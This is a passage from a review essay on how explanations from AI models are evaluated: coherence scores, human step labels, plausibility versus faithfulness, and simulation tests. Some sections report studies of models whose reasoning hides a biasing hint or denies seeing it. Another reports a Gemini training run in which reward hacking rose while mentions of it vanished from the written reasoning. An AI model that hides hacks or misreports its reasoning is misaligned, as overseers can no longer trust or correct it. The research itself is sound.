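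The table gives results from *ReCEval*. The researchers created the planted errors by changing good explanations from EntailmentBank, a dataset of deductive reasoning. The human judgements are of model-written explanations for GSM-8K (school mathematics) and DROP (questions about a paragraph).

| Compared with | ROSCOE contradiction scores | ReCEval correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: invented statement | 0.20 | 0.89 |
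| Planted: negated statement | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Planted: swapped text | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Human: overall quality, GSM-8K | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Human: coherence, GSM-8K | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Human: overall quality, DROP | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Human: coherence, DROP | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Contradiction scores are good at finding negated statements but poor at finding invented ones. Testing for entailment helps greatly with invented statements planted in explanations as a test. It helps much less with explanations that models wrote themselves, which can contain several errors at once and often involve arithmetic.

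The NLI model may not be the main obstacle. When Prasad and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to judge the planted errors instead, the results hardly changed (0.86, 0.91 and 0.38), although they tested only 50 explanations.

Some published figures look better because they are the best of several. On DROP, Golovneva and colleagues report a D of 0.584 between their contradiction scores and human judgements, but this is the highest value across all their error types. The D for overall quality in the table is 0.20.

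They also found that a cutoff chosen on one dataset may not work on another. For one ROSCOE score, a cutoff of about 0.95 separated explanations with repeated steps from clean ones in EntailmentBank. In a dataset of commonsense questions, the same cutoff would have flagged almost every explanation, including the clean ones. These scores are therefore safer for comparing explanations within one dataset than for passing or failing a single explanation.

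Researchers still use both sets of scores as baselines, but not always in their original form. In *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (2026), the ROSCOE baseline appears to be a rubric that a language model applies to the trace. Scores from such a rubric are not comparable with scores from the ROSCOE formulas.

### Step labels from people

People can instead label each step as correct or incorrect. The best-known collection of these labels is PRM800K, which covers solutions to competition mathematics problems. Developers use such labels to train process reward models, which score each step of a new solution.

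Labelling each step separately can miss a failure in the explanation as a whole. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether the director of *Please Give* or the director of *Moonstruck* was born first. In its trace, the model correctly identified the directors, gave their birth years as 1960 and 1926, and concluded that the director of *Moonstruck* was born first. It then answered "Please Give". The evidence supported every step, but together the steps showed that the answer should have been *Moonstruck*.

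To find out how common this is, Chu and colleagues collected 2,598 responses by three models to questions that require combining several facts. Two annotators checked each response, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. The annotators first judged whether each step had support and whether the trace addressed the question. They then saw the model's answer and judged whether the trace established it, and they saw the reference answer last. This order is worth copying because someone who knows that an answer is wrong may find faults in the steps leading to it.

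Before adjudication, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.726 for whether a step had support and 0.797 for whether the trace established the answer. In 313 responses, the trace either addressed the wrong question or failed to establish the answer. In 145 of these, every step had support, so checking only the steps would have missed nearly half of the failures.

Automatic tools that compare claims with evidence missed most of the 145 cases too. The best of three such tools caught 11.0% when set to flag no more than 5% of good traces. Language models caught more when asked whether the trace addressed the question (42.1%) or established the answer (42.8%). They were not given the evidence, so they had only the trace's link to the question or answer to check.

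### Step checks by language models

A language model can also look for errors in every step, but its labels need checking against human ones. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to tag errors in solutions to school mathematics problems, and called a solution coherent if it had none. They tested the tagger on 200 responses that people had labelled, 100 without errors and 25 for each of four error types. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for answering "no error" every time.

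They used these tags to study reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers. On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its traces counted as coherent. The original model scored 0% on these problems by definition, because a trace with a wrong answer could not count as coherent. The trained model also did better on problems that both models solved, which is a fairer comparison, but that result still depends on a weak tagger.

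Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, had GPT-4o-mini rate whole traces from 1 to 5 on coherence, faithfulness, utility and factuality. They use "faithfulness" to mean internal consistency without hidden shortcuts, rather than an accurate account of the model's process. In a blind study with 500 human-labelled samples, 78% of GPT-4o-mini's ratings were within one point of the human ones, and the Spearman correlation was 0.73. The correlation is more informative, because two raters choosing at random on a five-point scale would be within one point 52% of the time.

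The coherence ratings added little information beyond the faithfulness and utility ratings. All three correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, so they seem to have measured nearly the same thing. The judge also received the correct answer, which could have influenced all three. A coherence score from such a judge is best read as a general rating of reasoning quality, unless separate tests show that it responds specifically to contradictions or gaps.

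*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends using explicit checks rather than judgements of plausibility when a task allows it. A program can recalculate arithmetic, check a formal proof or repeat the tool calls in an agent's trace.

### Explanations that contradict each other

A model can give two explanations that are each coherent but cannot both be true. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) tried to produce such pairs with a model trained on e-SNLI. The model took a premise and a hypothesis, wrote an explanation, and then predicted the label from the explanation alone.

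In one case, the premise was that a man in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the model predicted entailment and explained that snowboarding is done outside. For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and explained that snowboarding is not done outside. Someone who read only the first explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

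The search for contradictions had four steps:

1. Train a second model to work backwards from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis.
2. Turn one of the original model's explanations into statements that conflict with it, by removing "not" or by rewriting, for example, "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" as "X implies Y".
3. Use the second model to generate a hypothesis that might lead to one of these conflicting statements.
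4. Give that hypothesis to the original model, and record a contradiction if its new explanation exactly matches one of the conflicting statements.

Camburu and colleagues started from 9,824 test items and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the generated hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.51% of the starting items. The method could miss contradictions that are worded differently, so this is not an estimate of how often the model contradicts itself. Three earlier attempts to find contradictions by reading through the model's explanations had found none. The model is much older than current language models, so the rate should not be applied to them, but they can still be tested by asking related questions and comparing the explanations.

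A contradiction between two explanations shows that at least one of them is unfaithful or that the model made at least one decision badly, but it does not show which. Suppose a model explains one answer about a picture with "there is a dog in the image" and another with "there is no dog in the image". It may have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in how the model processed the picture.

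### Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence

In philosophy of science, coherence can be a reason to accept a hypothesis. *Explanatory coherence* (Thagard, 1989) argues that people should accept a hypothesis if it coheres better overall than its competitors. A hypothesis coheres with the evidence it explains and with other hypotheses that help to explain that evidence. Contradictory statements are incoherent with each other. Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own, so a hypothesis that explains none of them gains little support, even if its parts fit together well.

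Thagard implemented the theory in a program called ECHO, which represents each statement as a unit in a network. Positive links join statements that cohere, and negative links join those that conflict. Activation spreads from the observations to the hypotheses that explain them, while rival hypotheses suppress each other. Once the network settles, each statement has a value between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). Thagard applied ECHO to historical cases such as Lavoisier's argument for oxygen against the older phlogiston theory.

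ECHO and a text score can give different results for the same statements. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives the example of two hypotheses, that the dinosaurs died out because of a meteorite and that they died out because the sea level fell. Both could be true, so an NLI model could reasonably label them neutral. Thagard treats them as incoherent with each other because they compete to explain the same event.

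The theory can also be applied to explanations of a model. Suppose one explanation of the film-review classifier is that it responds to praise such as "superb", and another is that it responds to the phrase "lead actress". Neither contains a contradiction. If the classifier also labels "The lead actress is dreadful" as positive, only the second explains both results, so Thagard's theory would favour it. An NLI-based score of either explanation's text would not change, because it does not depend on how the classifier behaves on other reviews. But a person has to tell ECHO which hypothesis explains which observation, so it is not a ready-made replacement for automatic scores.

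### Coherent but false, incoherent but right

The argument "All birds fly; penguins are birds; so penguins fly" contains no contradiction, and its conclusion follows from its premises, so it passes every check of the explanation alone. Comparing it with the input would catch the error only if the input included the fact that some birds cannot fly. Real traces fail this way too. Of the 484 wrong answers that Chu and colleagues collected, 199 came with a trace that addressed the question and whose premises established the answer.

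Deliberately misleading traces can also pass as coherent. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026), two people and a language model judged traces that the researchers had corrupted. All three agreed on 925 traces and judged 75.5% of those coherent. The standard was loose, since a trace only had to be a recognisable attempt at the question and could contain logical errors. Agreement between the two people was very high (a kappa of 0.93), but they were judging whether a trace was readable and relevant, not whether anyone should believe it.

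Coherence also does not show that an explanation is faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method, which is coherent and mathematically correct, but it actually got the answer a different way.

A genuine contradiction is more informative, because at least one of the two statements must be false. A reader can conclude this without knowing anything about the subject or the model, but needs more evidence to tell which statement is false. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes vaguer signs of incoherence as weak but useful symptoms of reasoning that has not settled.

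Correct answers can also come with invalid traces. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small language models on artificial arithmetic problems for which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct notation and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. For instance, a step might use the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of salivary glands in each manatee. If both happen to be 21, the total is still right, and a reader could easily miss the mistake.

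Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on traces with a 10% random shuffle of their text. None of the model's own traces passed the program's checks, yet it answered 60.1% of the hardest problems correctly, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces. Neither model had seen problems that hard in training, so memorisation is unlikely to explain these scores. An incoherent trace is a good reason to check an answer, but it does not show that the model guessed.

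## What a high plausibility score says about the model

An explanation can convince people even if it misdescribes how the model works, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it does addition did. But this one case does not show how well people can spot unfaithful explanations in general.

### Why people cannot judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. To judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, a person would have to know that reasoning already, and would then not need the explanation. Without that knowledge, people can only judge plausibility, which is whether the explanation seems reasonable to them.

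Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human-provided correct labels to test faithfulness. An explanation method should work for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, but comparing explanations with the right answer favours those that describe what the model should have done.

The argument applies to people who have only the explanation. A researcher can know one cause of an answer without understanding the whole model, for example by adding a hint to a question and checking that the answer changes. If the explanation then gives other reasons and doesn't mention the hint, it is at best incomplete. The researcher knows this from the experiment and could not have learned it from the explanation alone.

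### Explanations of answers with a known cause

In one experiment from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's examples so that the correct answer was always first. This steered models towards wrong answers on new questions, and the models' reasoning supported those answers without mentioning the pattern.

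*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates a similar test by asking a model whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. Silva is a footballer. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, so that B was "implausible", it chose B again and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws, not midfielders like Silva. Either explanation might convince someone who knows little about football. Only the comparison suggests that the position of the option affected the answer.

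The problem has persisted in reasoning models, which developers train to write a trace before answering. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later experiments in which such models explicitly denied in their traces that they saw any hints in a question, although their answers demonstrably depended on one.

Researchers disagree about what it shows when a trace omits a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a trace can still be faithful. Barez and colleagues would count the omission as a failure, since they require a trace to disclose every critical cause. The dispute is partly about definitions. The steps in a trace may have contributed to the answer even if the hint did too. But someone who reads traces to find improper influences needs to know about the hint, so a trace that omits it is inadequate for that purpose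 under either definition.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's reasoning text influenced later ones. They identified the influential steps using counterfactual measurements, which compare what happens with and without a change, and then asked participants to pick them out. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

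Combining people's answers helped only a little. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right 42% of the time. High agreement between raters shows that they read an explanation the same way, but this result is a reason not to treat it as evidence that they are right about the model. The study tested only one part of faithfulness, the influence of one step in a trace on another, but Levy and colleagues think people must recognise this influence to understand the model's process from its text.

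### The score depends on the model and the method

A plausibility score also combines two things researchers usually want to evaluate separately: whether the model has learned sensible reasons, and whether the explanation method correctly identifies the model's reasons. Suppose, for example, that the film-review classifier relies either on "superb" and "funny" or on the phrase "lead actress", and that a method highlights one or the other.

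| What the classifier relies on | What the method highlights | Plausibility | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "funny" | "superb", "funny" | High | Yes |
| "lead actress" | "superb", "funny" | High | No |
| "lead actress" | "lead actress" | Low | Yes |
| "superb", "funny" | "lead actress" | Low | No |

A high plausibility score can come from a sensible classifier or from a flawed one whose flaw the explanation hides. A low score is equally ambiguous, as *Towards Transparent AI* notes.

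A method can even produce plausible explanations without using the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) gives the example of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image. Its outline of a husky could pass for a heatmap of the parts of the image a classifier used, but it would be the same for every classifier. Nauta and colleagues warn that people cannot tell the outline from such a heatmap by looking.

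In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue against using plausibility to choose or optimise explanation methods. They compare an explanation method to a telescope. An explanation should be judged against the model's decision process, just as a telescope's image should be judged against the sky. On this analogy, choosing the most plausible method is like choosing the telescope whose images best match what the user expected to see.

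Their data show that the score can vary with the model and the task. They applied the same 12 methods to networks that graded brain tumours and networks that classified knee lesions, both from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. They measured plausibility as the share of a heatmap's important features that fell inside the lesion people had outlined. The methods scored significantly higher on the brain task, where the networks' mean accuracy was 89%, than on the knee task, where it was 70%. The methods' average scores on the two tasks were only moderately correlated, so the most plausible method for one model may not be the most plausible for another. But the tasks also differ in other ways, so the experiment does not show that more accurate models caused the higher scores.

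Choosing methods by plausibility can also hide a model's biases. In another of their examples, a classifier identifies a bee by the flower in the picture. A heatmap over the flower may leave the user unsure what mattered, but adding text that describes the highlighted features makes the reason clear. The explanation is still implausible, because a flower is a poor reason to call something a bee, but it helps the user understand the classifier better and see what is wrong with it.

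Jin and colleagues also argue, more formally, that plausibility cannot indicate faithfulness. A plausibility score compares the explanation with human reasons, while a faithfulness score compares it with the model, so they conclude that the two scores are independent once the explanation is fixed. This assumes that human reasons and the model's reasons have nothing in common beyond the explanation. But a model trained on human labels may well have learned some of the same reasons. If other tests show that a classifier relies on sensible features, an implausible highlight is some evidence that the explanation method is at fault. Plausibility cannot replace those tests, so the researcher needs them first.

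### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

People generally take a good argument as a sign that its conclusion is true. Jin and colleagues point out that developers of explanation methods rarely do anything to make a plausible explanation a sign that the model's answer is correct. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong answer a misleading explanation.

Suppose a model grades 100 brain tumours and gets 10 wrong. One method gives convincing explanations for 40% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and another does so for 70% of each. Switching to the second method raises the number of convincingly explained errors from four to seven and the number of convincingly explained correct answers from 36 to 63. With either method, 90% of the convincingly explained answers are correct, the same as the model's overall accuracy, so a convincing explanation doesn't help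 a doctor find the errors. Jin and colleagues prove that in this situation a doctor and a model together cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

In a comparison of 16 explanation methods, those with higher average plausibility also had a larger share of misleading explanations, and the correlation was high. An explanation counted as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the model's probability for the correct grade by more than a set threshold. The methods explained 370 predictions from five networks, each of which graded the same 74 brain scans. The networks differed only in their random starting values.

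This correlation is partly built into the definition, since raising the plausibility of every explanation will push some over the threshold. The practical problem remains, because choosing a method for its high average can still lead to more convincing errors. Another limitation, which Jin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the methods also differed in faithfulness. The five methods with similar, relatively high faithfulness showed the same tendency, but five were too few for a statistical test.

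The harm from misleading explanations depends on whether people act on them. Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs and graded the tumour as high or low. The surgeons first gave their own judgement, then saw the model's grade with a heatmap and made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement.

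Across 744 decisions, the heatmaps' average rating was 6.45 in the 649 where the surgeon's final grade agreed with the model's and 3.82 in the 95 where it didn't. After adjusting for how easy each scan was, Jin and colleagues concluded that plausible explanations made surgeons more likely to agree with the model.

The difference in ratings is large, but its cause is less certain. With only two grades to choose from, a surgeon who ignored the model would still often agree with it. A surgeon who already shared the model's opinion may also have been more inclined to say that the heatmap matched their judgement. Adjusting for the difficulty of the scans does not rule this out. A better test would be to look only at surgeons who initially disagreed with the model and check whether they changed their minds more often after seeing a heatmap they found plausible.

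### Readable traces and useful traces

Readers' ratings can also be a poor guide to what a reasoning trace is worth to a model. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small language models to answer questions about events that overlap in time. The facts needed for each answer came with the question. The researchers compared several kinds of training text:

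- traces written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, kept only where its answer was correct
- summaries of those traces by another model, GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the traces afterwards
- correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts

R1's own traces led to the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The program's traces were among the least helpful.

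People had the opposite preference. For each kind of text, 25 participants read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. These are some of the results:

| Statement rated | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step was easy to follow | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The reasoning had no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| The reasoning fitted the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |

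Participants rated R1's traces lowest on every statement and found them the most mentally demanding to read. A developer who chose training text by these ratings would have picked the program's traces and got a less accurate model.

Bhambri and colleagues label the last two statements in the table "faithfulness", but the one about gaps concerns coherence and the one about facts concerns agreement with the input. Participants had no information about how R1 had reached its answers, so their ratings cannot show whether its traces were faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Readers who see a "faithfulness" score from a user study should check what question participants answered.

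Training on R1's traces helps other models learn this task, but that doesn't show the traces are faithful either, because they could help even if R1 did not fully rely on them. Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces to improve accuracy and producing separate explanations for users. Those explanations would be easier to read but might not match the model's process.

### Training a model to look reasonable

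Agarwal and colleagues argue that the usual training of language models favours plausibility over faithfulness. Models first learn to imitate vast amounts of human writing, so their explanations resemble those people give. Many then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters can reward an explanation for making sense, but not for matching the model's internal process.

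A plausible explanation can be misleading. In one hypothetical example, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation lists white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which reassures the doctor, but the prediction is actually based on the day of the week and the time since the last appointment.

One experiment suggests that this concern is realistic. Jin and colleagues cite a study in which explanations that hid the unfair basis of a bail model's decisions increased trust in the model among 47 law students. The study's researchers designed the explanations to mislead. Agarwal and colleagues worry that ordinary training could have a similar effect unintentionally, though they argue for this and do not measure it.

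*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%, while the use of words related to hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

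Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. It also penalised talk of shortcuts rather than rewarding plausibility in general. Even so, it shows that pressure on what a model writes can make its reasoning look better while its behaviour gets worse.

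### The case for plausibility

Even a faithful explanation helps only if its users can understand it, which is why Sun treats plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as complementary. Jin and colleagues accept that familiar features are one way to make an explanation understandable.

Some users do not need to know how the model reached its answer. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks what 5! is. The model may have memorised the answer, but the student learns more from seeing that 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. This is a good reason to prefer that explanation, provided it is correct. A high plausibility rating from students would not show that it is correct, because students may not notice a mistake in a subject they are still learning.

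Developers can also improve the model itself by keeping the explanation method fixed and training the model to bring its highlights closer to human ones. The model may then learn to rely on better features. Jin and colleagues accept this benefit, and Kamp and colleagues found such gains when BERT detected arguments on unfamiliar topics. But the improvement is in the model, since the explanation method has not changed. If developers instead keep the model fixed and tune the method, they may only make the same decisions look better.

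Jin and colleagues would use plausibility only as a means to other goals, such as helping a doctor know when to doubt a model. For that goal, explanations should be more plausible when the model is right than when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this as the correlation between an explanation's plausibility and the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Unlike average plausibility, this measure penalises a method for making errors look convincing. For the 16 methods on the brain-tumour task, the correlations were only around 0.3 to 0.4.

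Faithfulness is also hard to measure, so researchers cannot simply replace plausibility scores with faithfulness scores. Many faithfulness tests delete the words an explanation names and check whether the prediction changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that language models may give different answers to the same prompt, or react when a comma is removed. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after every word expressing it has been deleted. They recommend accounting for this variation instead of relying on a single run. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies the model's process, so a perfectly faithful one will probably never exist. They want measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use, perhaps only for certain tasks or kinds of input.

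Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a model could list the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. The doctor can check each point against the patient's records, regardless of how the model produced the text. This works less well for an auditor who suspects that the model discriminates, because the auditor needs to know what influenced the decision, and patient records don't contain that information.

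They do not propose actionability as a substitute for faithfulness, and they warn that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This warning is hard to reconcile with their advice to treat self-explanations as arguments rather than accounts of the model's reasoning, unless the need for faithfulness depends on the action. Checking a diagnosis requires true and relevant evidence, while correcting or contesting the model's decision process requires a faithful account of it. Their opinion piece does not test actionability, but they suggest experiments that compare people's decisions with and without the explanations.

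Even if explanations helped users make better decisions, that would not show the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. But the highlights would be unfaithful in every case, because they have no connection to how the system reached its answer.

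## Testing whether explanations help people predict the model

An explanation that tells people how a model works should help them predict what the model will do. Researchers can check these predictions against the model's actual output, but they have no such check for ratings. Studies that use this method are called simulation tests because participants try to simulate the model.

### Three versions of the test

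Suppose the film-review classifier labels "The plot drags but the lead actress is superb and funny" as positive, and a method highlights "superb" and "funny". Researchers could test the highlight in three ways:

- **On the same input.** Participants guess the label from the review and the highlight, as in Chan and colleagues' study.
- **On new inputs.** Participants study several reviews with the model's labels and explanations. They then predict the labels of other reviews, for which they get no explanation.
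- **On altered inputs.** Participants see the review, its label and the highlight. They then predict the label of an edited version, such as "The plot drags but the lead actress is dull and funny".

People can often predict a model without any explanation. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, someone who reads each review and gives the correct label will match it 90% of the time. Researchers therefore also measure how accurately people predict the model without explanations, and subtract that from their accuracy with explanations to get the gain.

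Researchers can also choose test items so that simple strategies fail. If the model is wrong on half of the items, a participant who always gives the correct label will match the model only half the time. If half the altered inputs keep the model's original output, a participant who always predicts that output will also be right only half the time.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

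An explanation can make the label easy to guess by stating it, as in "The praise outweighs the complaint, so the review is positive." Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage. They count an explanation as leaking if a predictor can name the model's output from the explanation alone. Using a language model as the predictor, they estimated that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E and 97% of those in e-SNLI leak.

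Leakage can create an impressive gain, as in this invented example with 100 reviews:

| Explanations | Reviews | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 80 (100%) | 30 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 12 (60%) | 0 points |
| All | 100 | 68 (68%) | 92 (92%) | 24 points |

The overall gain is 24 points, but it vanishes among the reviews whose explanations do not give the label away.

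Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted score is the unweighted average of the gains in the two groups, so the larger group doesn't dominate. Here it would be 15 points. The average still counts gains from leaking explanations, so papers should also report the gain in each group.

On e-SNLI, the predictor was right 99.97% of the time with one model's explanations, but the leakage-adjusted score was only 4.34 points. With another model's explanations, it was right 93.72% of the time, but the adjusted score was −15.83 because the explanations that didn't leak the model's answer tended to mislead the predictor.

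Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious. But leakage seems to affect ratings. When crowd workers rated explanations from 1 to 5, their ratings were more closely related to whether an explanation leaked the answer than to whether it helped the predictor. A high rating may therefore partly reflect that an explanation states the answer.

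Testing on new or altered inputs avoids most of this problem, because participants have to predict the model's output on a different input from the one explained.

### Five methods tested on people

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) ran both of these tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One classifier labelled film review excerpts as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

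They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gives the most important words or features with their estimated weights. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction, such as "the review contains *bittersweet*". The prototype method shows a similar example that the model uses for comparison. The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the prediction flips. The composite method combines all four.

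For new inputs, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 others. They then studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions on the same inputs. For altered inputs, they predicted the model's output twice, once without an explanation of the original output and once with it.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The columns group the same responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

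| Method | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two changes were statistically significant at the 5% level, those for LIME on income records and prototypes on altered inputs. Even if no explanation helped, about one in 20 such comparisons would pass that threshold by chance. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed moderate gains. No group repeated the predictions without explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

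A true explanation can leave out what people need to predict the model. For example, the model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave "bittersweet" as the reason. The altered version began "A teary film", and its label changed to negative. Anchor's rule covers only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help participants predict the change.

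Participants also rated from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict whether a participant would correctly predict the system's output on the altered input. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. On income records, composite explanations had the second-highest average rating but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. The intervals are consistent with a weak relationship, but a researcher could not have used the ratings to choose the most helpful method.

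### Precision and generality

Written explanations often imply how a model will respond to many other inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met such expectations.

In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was reasonable, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted that GPT-4 would answer yes to the second question.

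Language models wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Annotators then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, whereas "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about pigs and chopsticks. Chen and colleagues dropped the questions without an implied answer and calculated two scores from the rest:

precision = share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer

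generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions

If an explanation implies answers to eight questions and the model gives six of those answers, the explanation's precision is 0.75. Its generality is higher when the eight questions are more varied. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it covers more varied questions, though it may be less precise.

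On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. These figures are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers without the explanation. To check that the score responds to bad explanations, they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

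Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility. Chen and colleagues compared four explanations for each question, and the average rank correlation between precision and people's plausibility ratings was 0.021. The ratings were noisy, but annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.376 with one another, so that noise alone does not explain the result. Each precision score was also based on at most ten questions, which would make any real relationship look weaker. Still, the study found no sign that choosing the explanation people find most convincing would help them predict the model.

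These scores require the model to give one of a few fixed answers. For open-ended tasks such as summarising, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) defines precision by whether the model's output is among those a reader would expect.

### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) measured the baseline that Chen and colleagues had left out. In the study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. One original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone changed them to the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

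Participants' mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they saw the explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. It varied far more between types of follow-up question than between the two conditions:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds context | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Replaces a key word | 76% | 80% | +4 |
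| Changes an assumption | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Changes a word of degree ("all" to "some") | 82% | 84% | +2 |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |

The paper gives no significance test, but the margin of error can be roughly estimated. With 100 questions of each type, an overall gain of two points is about 14 more correct answers out of 700. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about five points, so the true effect could be anything from a three-point loss to a seven-point gain. For a single type, the margin would be about 11 points, so even the six-point gain for added context could easily be noise.

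Pairing each person's answers to the same question could make the estimate more precise, but answers from the same person are not independent, which makes it less precise. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve people's predictions, but acknowledge that the study was small. The data are compatible with a modest benefit but don't establish one.

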